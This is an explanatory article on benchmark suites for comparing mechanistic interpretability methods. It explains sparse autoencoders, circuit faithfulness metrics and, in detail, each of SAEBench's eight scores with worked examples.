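# Shared benchmark suites for comparing mechanistic interpretability methods

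## What is being compared, and why were common tests needed?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal workings. Researchers record the numbers a network produces while it processes an input, change some of them, and see how the output changes. The field has many competing methods and, until recently, had few agreed ways of telling which ones work. Since early 2024, researchers have built several shared test suites, or benchmarks, which run competing methods on the same models and data and score them the same way. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released *SAEBench*, a suite for a tool called the sparse autoencoder, as a beta on December 10, 2024. They released version 1.0 with a full paper the following March (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) released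 *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that April for methods that locate behaviors and concepts inside a model.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that the network's layers update in turn. Layer $i$ receives the vector $x_i$, computes $y_i$ from it, and passes $x_i + y_i$ to the next layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention layers, each made up of several attention heads, move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small ordinary neural networks) transform each token's vector separately. The model turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a higher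 logit means a more probable token.

An activation is the vector the network holds at one layer and one token. In Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, such a vector has 4,096 coordinates. A neuron is one coordinate, though authors disagree about which coordinates should be called neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the term for places where the architecture makes the axes special, as in an MLP layer, which applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. The residual stream has no special axes. Its coordinates could be mixed by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow adjusted to undo the mixing, which would change what each coordinate means without changing the model's behavior. Mueller and colleagues call any single dimension of a hidden vector a neuron, and they use this broader meaning when they compare sparse autoencoders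 with "neurons".

Some neurons in vision models respond to curves and little else, which makes them convenient to interpret. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little.

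Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in a network small enough to draw. They trained it to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Packing features this way causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbors, but this does little harm if features are rarely active together. High-dimensional spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how far the toy results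 carry over to real networks. If they do, reading a model one coordinate at a time won't work, and researchers need to look for directions instead.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find those directions without anyone having to say in advance what they should mean. It is a small second network, which researchers train on a large pile of activations collected from the model under study. In its basic form, as Karvonen and colleagues set it out, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $h$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $h$:

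$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so many entries of $h$ can be exactly zero. Each entry is a latent, with a strength on the given input (its value in $h$) and a fixed direction (its column in $W_D$). The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active (nonzero) latents' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Llama2-7B's 4,096 coordinates. Dictionaries elsewhere have as many as a million.

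Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' strengths times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Raising $\lambda$ makes the SAE use fewer latents for each activation, but usually makes the reconstruction less accurate. The decoder's columns have to keep a fixed length during training. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to match. After training, researchers report L0, the average number of latents active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 50 represents each activation with 50 latents on average, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. Later designs vary this setup. The TopK SAE, for instance, has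 no penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents.

The loss does not measure meaning. Researchers hope that if a model's activations really are sums of a few directions out of many, a network forced to rewrite them that way will learn the same directions.

### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

Researchers use SAEs to study what an activation contains. In a different line of work, researchers look for the parts of the model that carry out a given behavior. They can represent a transformer as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of that graph that they propose is responsible for a task.

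The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", and a simple way to find it is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher score than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average margin is 3.56 logits. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behavior to 26 heads. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

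To test such a claim, researchers ablate parts of the model, which means replacing their output with something uninformative. They can use zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a part's usual output as a baseline. Wang and colleagues instead used the part's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. That average keeps what the sentences have in common (that a name comes next) and removes what varies (which name).

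Activation patching replaces a component's output with the one it produces on another specific input. For example, we can run GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentence but set one attention head to the value it takes on "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". If the model's preference for "Mary" drops sharply, that head was carrying information the task needs. If nothing changes, the head is probably not involved, but other heads may be compensating for it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the main name-copying heads together, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been doing something else began copying the name.

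The second sentence here is a counterfactual input, and the choice of input affects what the experiment tests. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning theory, states the general rule that a mechanistic explanation always holds relative to a behavior and a distribution of examples. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the counterfactual uses a random name, the experiment tests how the model picks the right name over a random one, which is a narrower question than how it produces the right name at all.

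### Two questions

The suites therefore deal with two questions. One is which dictionary best describes a model's activations, which SAEBench tests for SAEs. The other is which method best locates the parts of a model responsible for a behavior, which MIB tests.

The division has some overlap. On the *MIB* project page, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues sort most methods into those that localize, those that featurize (re-express an activation in new coordinates where a concept may be easier to isolate) and those that do both. An SAE is one kind of featurizer. MIB therefore has one track for circuits and another for single concepts. In the concept track, SAEs are compared with methods that learn their coordinates from labeled examples.

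### How researchers judged methods before the suites

Between 2023 and early 2025, researchers proposed many SAE variants, including Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Switch. Most of the papers introducing them used the same kind of graph as evidence, plotting reconstruction quality against L0. A new design was considered better if its curve lay above the old one. Researchers measured reconstruction quality either by squared error or by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the language model and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text.

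This graph is popular because it needs no labels, takes little compute, and tracks what the SAE's training optimizes. The alternatives had limits. Several groups had a language model describe each latent and checked whether the description predicted when the latent would fire, but Karvonen and colleagues recount that this method had trouble distinguishing architectures. Tests on models trained to play board games offered known correct features (the state of the board) but did not transfer to language. Other groups built reference dictionaries by hand from the Mary and John circuit, which worked only for that task.

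But a better curve does not always mean a better explanation. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate this with a limiting case, an SAE with infinitely many latents and an L0 of 1. It could store every activation the model ever produces as a separate dictionary entry. Each activation would then switch on exactly one latent and the decoder would reproduce it perfectly, so no real SAE could beat it on the graph. It would also be useless, because a list of all the activations is no easier to understand than the activations themselves. For example, the entries for two sentences about Paris would have nothing in common.

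Real dictionaries are finite, so nobody has trained one like this, but they face a milder form of the same pressure. For instance, a "mammal" latent may not activate on pigs because a "pig" latent already covers them. This reduces the number of active latents by one but leaves odd gaps in what the "mammal" latent covers. I think the example shows only that reconstruction at a given sparsity can improve without understanding improving. Finding out how often that happens in practice would require some other score.

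In circuit research, by contrast, everyone reported the same quantity, faithfulness, but computed it differently. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior when the rest of the model is ablated. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices that go into computing it, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to replace the ablated activations with, and at which tokens. They compared seven well-known papers and found that no two had made the same six choices.

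The differences are not cosmetic. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit margin. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit again under other reasonable settings:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes pushed the score up. With edges and specific token positions, the setting closest to the original hypothesis, the median came out well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model does.
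- Patching in activations from a single other sentence, instead of an average, pushed it down. So did ablating at every token position.
- Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than averaging the margins first, and a few single prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

Which edges belong in a circuit can depend on how they are ablated. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its algorithm was known exactly. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes that information and breaks the model, so the edge belongs in the circuit, whereas patching from another input leaves the information intact, so the edge does not belong. Both answers are right, each for its own version of the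 task. An earlier comparison had used the zero-ablation circuit as the truth while testing three search algorithms that rely on patching, and because of this mismatch all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues removed the mismatch, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Mueller and colleagues add that "faithfulness" covered two different aims. Some researchers wanted to find the parts that help a model do a task well, while others wanted every part that affects the outcome, including those that push toward the wrong answer. Many papers pursued one aim but scored their results against the other. MIB scores each aim separately and provides a fixed counterfactual for every input, so that methods are compared on the same task. These shared conventions make scores comparable, but they don't guarantee that the conventions themselves are right.

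### The main suites

Both problems stem from the lack of ground truth. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) argues that without it, nobody can verify whether an SAE latent is a genuine feature or a geometric artifact of the reconstruction. Some suites address this by using models or data with a known structure. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses 86 small transformers trained to contain predetermined circuits, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Other suites test whether a method is useful. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares SAEs with plain prompting and finetuning at detecting concepts and steering a model's output toward them.

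| Suite | Date | What it compares | Type of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, by Huang and colleagues | February 2024 | Featurizers, on isolating one attribute of an entity (a city's country, say) | Average of two rates: the target attribute changes, the others stay put |
| InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues | July 2024 | Circuit-finding methods, on transformers with built-in circuits | Agreement with the known circuit |
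| SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues | December 2024 (beta), March 2025 (1.0) | SAE designs, sizes and sparsities | Eight separate metrics, with no overall total |
| AxBench, by Wu and colleagues | January 2025 | SAEs, probes, steering vectors, prompting and finetuning | Concept detection against labels; steering as rated by a language model from 0 to 2 |
| MIB, by Mueller and colleagues | April 2025 | Circuit-finding methods; featurizers | Faithfulness under intervention, plus agreement with one known circuit |
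| SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | February 2026 | SAE designs, on artificial activations | Match with the known features |

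## What does SAEBench measure?

SAEBench scores an SAE on eight metrics, which Karvonen and colleagues group under four desirable qualities. One metric measures reconstruction, or how well the SAE preserves the model's behavior. One measures interpretability, or how well people can understand its latents. Two measure concept detection, or how well single latents match recognizable concepts, and four measure disentanglement, or how well the SAE separates unrelated concepts into different latents.

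Karvonen and colleagues also set five requirements for the suite as a whole. Its scores had to cover a wide range of SAE behavior (diversity), and other researchers had to be able to add new scores in a standard format (extensibility). A full evaluation had to take no more than one to two hours per SAE (speed), run from a single script (automation) and give the same result every time (reproducibility). For speed, three of the eight scores use activations that the software has saved in advance, so it doesn't have to rerun the language model for each new SAE.

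Each evaluation needs a trained SAE and the language model whose activations it was trained on. Most of the published results use Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and an SAE that reconstructs the residual stream at layer 12, where each activation has 2,304 coordinates.

### Loss recovered at a given L0

The reconstruction score comes from the usual graph of reconstruction quality against L0. To judge quality, the software takes 3,200 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long, and measures the model's cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that really comes next. It does this once on the untouched model ($H_{\text{orig}}$), once with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of the activation $x$ ($H^*$), and once with zeros in place of $x$ ($H_0$). The score is

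$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Suppose the model's loss is 2.5 with the original activation, 2.8 with the reconstruction and 12.5 with zeros. The score is $(2.8 - 12.5)/(2.5 - 12.5) = 0.97$. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means that it raises the loss as much as zeros do.

Wiping out the residual stream raises the loss so much that an SAE can do real damage and still score high. In this example, an SAE that raised the loss by a full point would score 0.90. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, that increase means the model typically gives the right token little more than a third of the probability it gave before. Small differences near the top of the scale can therefore matter.

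The software measures L0 separately, on 32,000 passages. Loss recovered means little without L0, as the suite's principal component analysis (PCA) baseline shows. PCA re-expresses data along perpendicular axes, starting with the axis along which the data vary most. Karvonen and colleagues fitted it to 200 million activations and treated each axis as a latent. This baseline reconstructs every activation perfectly but doesn't simplify any of them, because nearly all of its 2,304 latents are active at once. Karvonen and colleagues consider a good curve of loss recovered against L0 necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

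### Automated interpretability

SAEBench's automated interpretability score comes from an older test of whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. The test needs no labeled data, so it can cover latents that don't match any predefined concept.

The software runs the SAE over 2 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and samples 1,000 latents that fire at least occasionally. For each latent, it collects the passages with the strongest activations and a sample of the other passages where the latent fires, favoring stronger activations, and marks the tokens where it fires. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes a short description from these passages, such as "words related to broadcasting". The software then assembles 14 unmarked passages in random order. Two have the latent's strongest activations, two come from the other passages where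 it fires, again favoring stronger activations, and ten are random. GPT-4o-mini uses the description to predict which of the 14 make the latent fire. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

A high score should mean that someone who reads a one-line description of a latent would know roughly where it fires. The useful range of scores is narrower than 0 to 100%. If none of the ten random passages happens to activate the latent, a judge that always answered "none of them" would be right on 10 of 14 passages, or 71% of the time. The score also depends only on where the latent fires, not on its direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction.

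### Sparse probing, and the version with 113 datasets

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. If an ordinary probe can distinguish French text from other languages, the activations contain that information, but it could be spread over hundreds of coordinates. Sparse probing limits the probe to $k$ SAE latents. With $k = 1$, it tests whether the SAE has a single latent for "this text is French".

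SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets:

- short biographies, labeled by profession
- Amazon reviews, labeled by product category and by whether the review is positive
- European Parliament proceedings, labeled by language
- code from GitHub, labeled by programming language
- news articles, labeled by topic

Each task has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, truncated to 128 tokens. The software encodes every token with the SAE and averages each latent's activation over the text. It then picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, trains a logistic regression on those alone, and reports its accuracy on the test examples. Karvonen and colleagues ran this with one, two and five latents and focused on one. Using a single raw coordinate of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream instead gives an accuracy of 0.65.

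The choice of $k$ reflects a view of what a good dictionary looks like. Someone inspecting a concept would like it to have one latent. But a model may represent some concepts in several dimensions, and an SAE that spread such a concept over three latents would lose points at $k = 1$ even though it might be describing the model correctly.

The software now includes a second version of this test, called sae-probes. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), it was added after SAEBench was published. It uses 113 datasets with one yes-or-no task each, while the original uses five datasets. Its logistic regression penalizes large weights, and the software sets the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out parts of the training data. Cross-validation makes the score depend less on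 one arbitrary training setting, and the larger number of tasks makes it depend less on the choice of datasets.

The tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined whether SAEs help with probing at all. According to PyPI's *sae probes* page, their package can also train probes on the model's raw activations as a baseline, or on scarce and unbalanced data. The standard SAE test uses the ordinary balance of data.

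### RAVEL

Sparse probing tests whether a latent correlates with a concept. RAVEL tests whether changing latents changes the model's output, and whether that change is limited to one fact. SAEBench adapts RAVEL from Huang and colleagues' general test of featurizers.

The standard example is to make the model treat Paris as a Japanese city where people still speak French. The software uses the SAE to encode the activation at the token "Paris" in one prompt and at "Tokyo" in another. It then replaces the values of some of Paris's latents with Tokyo's, decodes the result, puts it back into the residual stream at "Paris" and lets the model continue. If the SAE keeps country and language in separate latents, swapping the right ones should make the model complete a prompt about Paris's country with "Japan" and a prompt about its language with "French".

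SAEBench chooses which latents to move by learning a mask with one switch per latent. It trains the mask on 7,000 examples, half for changing the target attribute and half for leaving the others alone, and tests it on 3,000 more. Switches can be partly on at first, but by the end of training each is fully on or off. Huang and colleagues instead used a linear probe to pick the latents. Because the mask is trained with labels, RAVEL tests whether a good choice of latents exists within the SAE's dictionary, not whether a researcher could find it by reading descriptions of latents.

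SAEBench does this for cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel Prize winners (country of birth, field and gender). It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model's answers are most accurate, since an attribute can't be meaningfully changed if the model gets it wrong to begin with. The cause score is how often the target attribute changes to the intended value, and the isolation score is how often the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average. For example, Chanin measured a cause score of 0.676 and an isolation score of 0.736 for one SAE with about 65,000 latents, so its final score is 0.706.

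Because the final score averages the cause and isolation scores, 0.5 is a poor result. Copying nothing from Tokyo would change neither Paris's country nor its language, giving a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1. Copying everything would roughly reverse those scores. As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that learns its own directions along with the mask, and it scored 0.87.

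In RAVEL, the model also has to work from the SAE's reconstruction alone, which never matches the original activation exactly. In the two probe-based tests described below, the software adds the missing part back after editing latents, so that the edit is the only change. Karvonen and colleagues left this step out of RAVEL because it often lowered the score by about 0.02.

### Feature absorption

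The "mammal" latent that fails to fire on pigs is a case of feature absorption, which can arise whenever one concept implies another. For example, the token "short" starts with S, so an SAE with separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" would need both to represent it. The SAE can use one fewer active latent by including the "starts with S" direction in the "short" latent, so that the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on that token.

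The general latent then looks reliable but isn't. It might fire on 95% of the tokens that begin with S and fail on an arbitrary 5%, and a researcher couldn't tell from its description which ones. Anyone who used it to detect words beginning with S would miss "short", and deleting it would remove only part of the concept.

SAEBench tests this using the first letter of each token, because the right answer is always known. It takes all the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist of English letters, uses 80% for training and 20% for testing, and goes through four steps for each letter.

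1. It trains an ordinary probe on the model's activations to recognize the letter. The probe's direction, $p$, stands in for the true "starts with S" direction.
2. It finds the SAE's main latent for the letter by sparse probing with $k = 1$. Further latents join the main set if each one raises the probe's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) by more than 0.03. This allows for an SAE that has, say, separate latents for capital and small S.
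3. On each test token that the probe gets right, it adds up how much the main latents contribute along $p$ and compares this with how far the model's own activation extends along $p$. If the main latents account for all of it, absorption is 0 for that token.
4. If they fall short, it adds up what the other active latents contribute along $p$ and computes their share.

With $a_i$ for the strength of latent $i$ and $d_i$ for its direction, the share is

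$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

Here is an invented case with three tokens, in which the model's activation always extends 10 units along the S direction:

| Token | From the main "starts with S" latent | From other latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 10 | 0 | 0 |
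| sister | 6 | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| short | 0 | 8 | 8/8 = 1 |

The average is 0.42. Karvonen and colleagues report 1 minus the average so that higher scores are better, as with SAEBench's other metrics. This SAE would score 0.58.

The row for "sister" shows how SAEBench's absorption metric differs from earlier versions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, who described absorption in 2024, looked for cases where the main latents miss a letter and another latent represents it instead. They confirmed these cases by ablating that latent and checking that the model's spelling got worse. Ablation doesn't work in late layers, because the model has already moved the information to another token. SAEBench's December 2024 beta replaced the ablation test with one that uses the probe direction, but still counted only cases where the main latents failed completely. Karvonen and colleagues then inspected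 SAEs by hand and found many cases where the main latent fired weakly or several latents together represented the letter. Version 1.0 counts these too.

The absorption metric counts absorbing latents very liberally. Its formula has thresholds for how closely a latent must align with $p$ and how much it must contribute to count as absorbing. The default settings switch these thresholds off, so any active latent other than the main ones counts if its contribution is positive. Some of those contributions could be incidental overlap between crowded directions, rather than clear absorption as in the "short" example. A good absorption score is therefore best read as meaning that the main latents carry nearly all of the letter information in the SAE's description.

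### Unlearning

The unlearning score measures whether someone could use the SAE to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while keeping the rest of its knowledge. The test questions come from WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice dataset on dangerous biology.

To choose latents, the software counts how often each one fires on biology texts and on Wikipedia articles. It discards latents that fire too often on Wikipedia and keeps those that fire most often on the biology texts. Whenever one of these latents activates, the software sets it to a large negative value, which pushes the activation away from the latent's direction. Two cutoffs for Wikipedia firing (0.1% and 1%), two numbers of latents (10 and 20) and four negative values (from −25 to −200) give 16 combinations.

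For each combination, the model answers the WMDP-bio questions and a set of harmless ones on US history, geography, computer science and human aging, taken from the general-knowledge test MMLU. Both sets contain only questions that the unmodified model gets right however the answer options are ordered, so accuracy starts at 100%. The software discards combinations that bring MMLU accuracy down to 99% or less. From the rest, it picks the one with the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy, and the lower that accuracy is, the better the unlearning score. For instance, it would discard a setting that cuts WMDP-bio accuracy to 60% but MMLU accuracy to 97%, and keep a milder one that cuts them to 85% and 99.5%.

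The unlearning test is closer to a practical task than the first-letter test is, but it covers only one task. Gemma-2-2B did well enough for a drop in accuracy to be meaningful on only one of the available unlearning test sets. The score is also the best of 16 attempts, chosen using the same questions that produced the score, so it is probably a little higher than someone would get by fixing the settings in advance.

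### Spurious correlation removal

Unlearning can succeed even if the SAE has spread a concept over many latents, because changing a few of them strongly may be enough to change the model's behavior. For the last two scores, the software sets latents to zero instead. Zeroing removes a concept completely only if the chosen latents contain all of it, and leaves other concepts unchanged only if those latents contain nothing else. Karvonen and colleagues call these two properties completeness and isolation.

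Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced both tests a few months before SAEBench, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They started from SHIFT, a procedure in which a person looks at the latents that influence a classifier and deletes those unrelated to its task. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) does the same without the person.

The software first trains a deliberately biased probe to distinguish male professors from female nurses, using only biographies of these two groups. Because profession and gender always match in this data, the probe can use either or a mixture of both. The software then tests the probe on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses. Gender is the spurious signal if the goal is to keep profession.

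To find the gender latents, the software trains another probe on gender alone and gives each latent an attribution score:

$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $d$ is the latent's direction and $P$ is the gender probe's weight vector, so $d \cdot P$ is how strongly one unit of the latent moves the probe. The second factor is the difference between the latent's average strength on one gender and on the other. A latent that fires on "she" would score high on both factors. A latent for full stops fires equally often in both groups, so its score is near zero whatever its direction. The software sets the top $N$ latents to zero and measures the biased probe's accuracy at telling professors from nurses in the balanced set. The SCR score is

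$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the biased probe's accuracies before and after the ablation, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly to predict profession. If the biased probe's accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the ideal probe's is 0.95, the score is $0.15/0.35$, or about 0.43, meaning that removing the latents closed about 43% of the gap. The score is negative if ablation lowers the biased probe's accuracy.

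The example of removing gender from a profession classifier is a little misleading for larger models. On the balanced set, profession and gender point the same way for half the people and opposite ways for the other half. A biased probe can get both labels right for the first half, but only one of them for the second, so its accuracies on the two labels can average at most 75%. The more it relies on one signal, the less room there is to improve on that signal. In the earlier paper, Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on Pythia-70M, a very small model, leaned toward gender, while probes on Gemma-2-2B leaned toward profession. For Gemma they therefore had to remove profession and see whether the probe got better at gender. These were the best results with any SAE for professors and nurses:

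| Model | Signal removed | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Gender | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.77 → 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Profession | 0.86 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.83 |

"Spurious" here means whichever signal the test removes. SAEBench uses four pairs of professions, where the other signal is gender, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, where the other signal is positive or negative sentiment.

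The number of latents removed also affects the result. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a results page for an SAE with about 16,000 latents, gives an SCR score of 0.13 for removing 2 latents, 0.37 for 20, 0.41 for 50 and 0.34 for 500. The score presumably falls at 500 because removing hundreds of latents takes out information that the probe needs. At 500 latents, the page also shows −0.02 for removing one signal of each pair and 0.33 for removing the other. The overall score is higher than both, so it can't be their average. It would be consistent with scoring each pair in whichever direction leaves more room to improve. Karvonen and colleagues use 20 latents for their main results because a person could inspect that many by hand.

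The original SHIFT procedure had someone judge what each latent means, but SCR omits this step. In the earlier paper, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check the selected latents. Scores with and without this check correlated at 0.81. SAEBench leaves the check out to save money and avoid the model's biases.

### Targeted probe perturbation

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) needs data with two labels that can be made to coincide, and few datasets have them. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works with any text dataset that has several classes. For TPP, SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories.

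The software trains one probe for each class, which separates, for example, accountants from a random mix of the others. It then picks the latents that do most to make the accountant probe say "accountant", using the same attribution formula as SCR, and sets them to zero. If the SAE keeps the professions apart, the accountant probe should get much worse and the other four should hardly change. Write $A_j$ for the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ on intact activations, and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy after the latents for class $i$ are gone. The score is

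$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i = j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

or the average drop for the targeted probe minus the average drop for the rest. Take three classes whose probes all start at 0.90. Without the accountant latents, the accountant probe falls to 0.60, the architect probe to 0.88 and the attorney probe to 0.86. The targeted drop is 0.30, the other drops average 0.03, and accountants contribute 0.27 to the score. The software repeats this for every class and averages.

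Karvonen and colleagues print the formula with both differences reversed, as $A_{i,j} - A_j$, which would turn the 0.27 into −0.27 and give better SAEs lower scores. The mistake seems to be only in the printed formula. For one SAE with 20 latents removed, a results file from the software on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists an intended drop of 0.334, an unintended drop of 0.119 and a total of 0.214. Chanin also describes the score as the targeted drop minus the other drops.

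The same file shows how much an average can hide. Its totals for 20 and for 500 removed latents are almost identical, but they come about in different ways:

| Data | 20 latents: targeted drop − other drops | 500 latents: targeted drop − other drops |
|---|---|---|
| Professions | 0.436 − 0.204 = 0.232 | 0.466 − 0.376 = 0.090 |
| Product categories | 0.231 − 0.035 = 0.196 | 0.435 − 0.096 = 0.339 |
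| Average of the two | 0.214 | 0.214 |

For professions, removing 20 latents is nearly enough to ruin the targeted probe, and removing more mostly damages the other probes. For product categories, 20 latents capture only about half of what the probe relies on. A probe that guesses on evenly split data is still right half the time, so its accuracy can hardly drop by more than 0.5, and the score can hardly exceed 0.5 either. Single classes can also score below zero. One product category in the file scores −0.018 with only two latents removed, because its own probe improved slightly.

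### What a run costs, and why there is no total

Karvonen and colleagues timed the suite on one NVIDIA RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The software can reuse setup work, such as saved activations and trained probes, for other SAEs.

| Score | Minutes per SAE | Minutes of setup |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered and L0 | 9 | 0 |
| Automated interpretability | 9 | 0 |
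| Sparse probing | 3 | 15 |
| RAVEL | 45 | 45 |
| Feature absorption | 26 | 33 |
| Unlearning | 10 | 33 |
| SCR | 6 | 22 |
| TPP | 2 | 5 |
| Total (as reported) | 110 | 152 |

The total of 110 minutes is just within the two-hour limit. The paper also gives a total of 65 minutes, which excludes RAVEL. The sae-probes test adds 5 minutes per SAE and 25 minutes of setup, according to *SAE Bench*, the software's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The page recommends a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and warns that saved activations can take up to 100 GB of disk space. Researchers can test their own SAE if it has functions for encoding and decoding. A frozen copy of the software reproduces the paper's results, but automated interpretability is harder to freeze because it calls a model on OpenAI's servers that the company could change or withdraw.

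SAEBench produces eight scores, which Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine into a total because people want different things from an SAE. Someone who plans to read latents by hand cares most about interpretability, while someone who wants to run the model on reconstructed activations cares about loss recovered. The scores also differ in scale and noise. TPP can't go much above 0.5, for example, while loss recovered is often close to 1, so a plain average would give them unequal influence that nobody chose. Any other set of weights would be just as arbitrary.

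A single SAE's eight scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because many of them depend on L0. One SAE could score higher than another on RAVEL just because more of its latents are active. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend training several SAEs of each design, with L0 from 20 to 200, and comparing their curves of score against L0 with those of baselines trained on the same data.

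## Which sparse autoencoders did SAEBench favor?

Karvonen and colleagues followed this advice by training more than 200 SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. The SAEs covered seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 or 640. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens from the Pile in the same order, so differences in score shouldn't come from the training data. The sparsities match less closely, because a TopK SAE hits its target L0 by construction, while designs that rely on a penalty only land near it.

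One design, the Matryoshka SAE, led on most measures of concept detection and disentanglement at the usual sparsities, although several others reconstructed activations better.

### The seven designs

Most of the designs differ in their rule for which latents can be active. The table ranks them from best to worst by loss recovered on Gemma-2-2B, for SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100.

| Design | What distinguishes it |
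|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Fixes the total number of active latents over a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ strongest latents for every token |
| JumpReLU | Gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets it to zero below that |
| Gated | Decides whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is |
| Matryoshka | Adds nested dictionaries to BatchTopK |
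| P-anneal | Starts with the basic penalty on total strength and gradually makes it more like a count of active latents |
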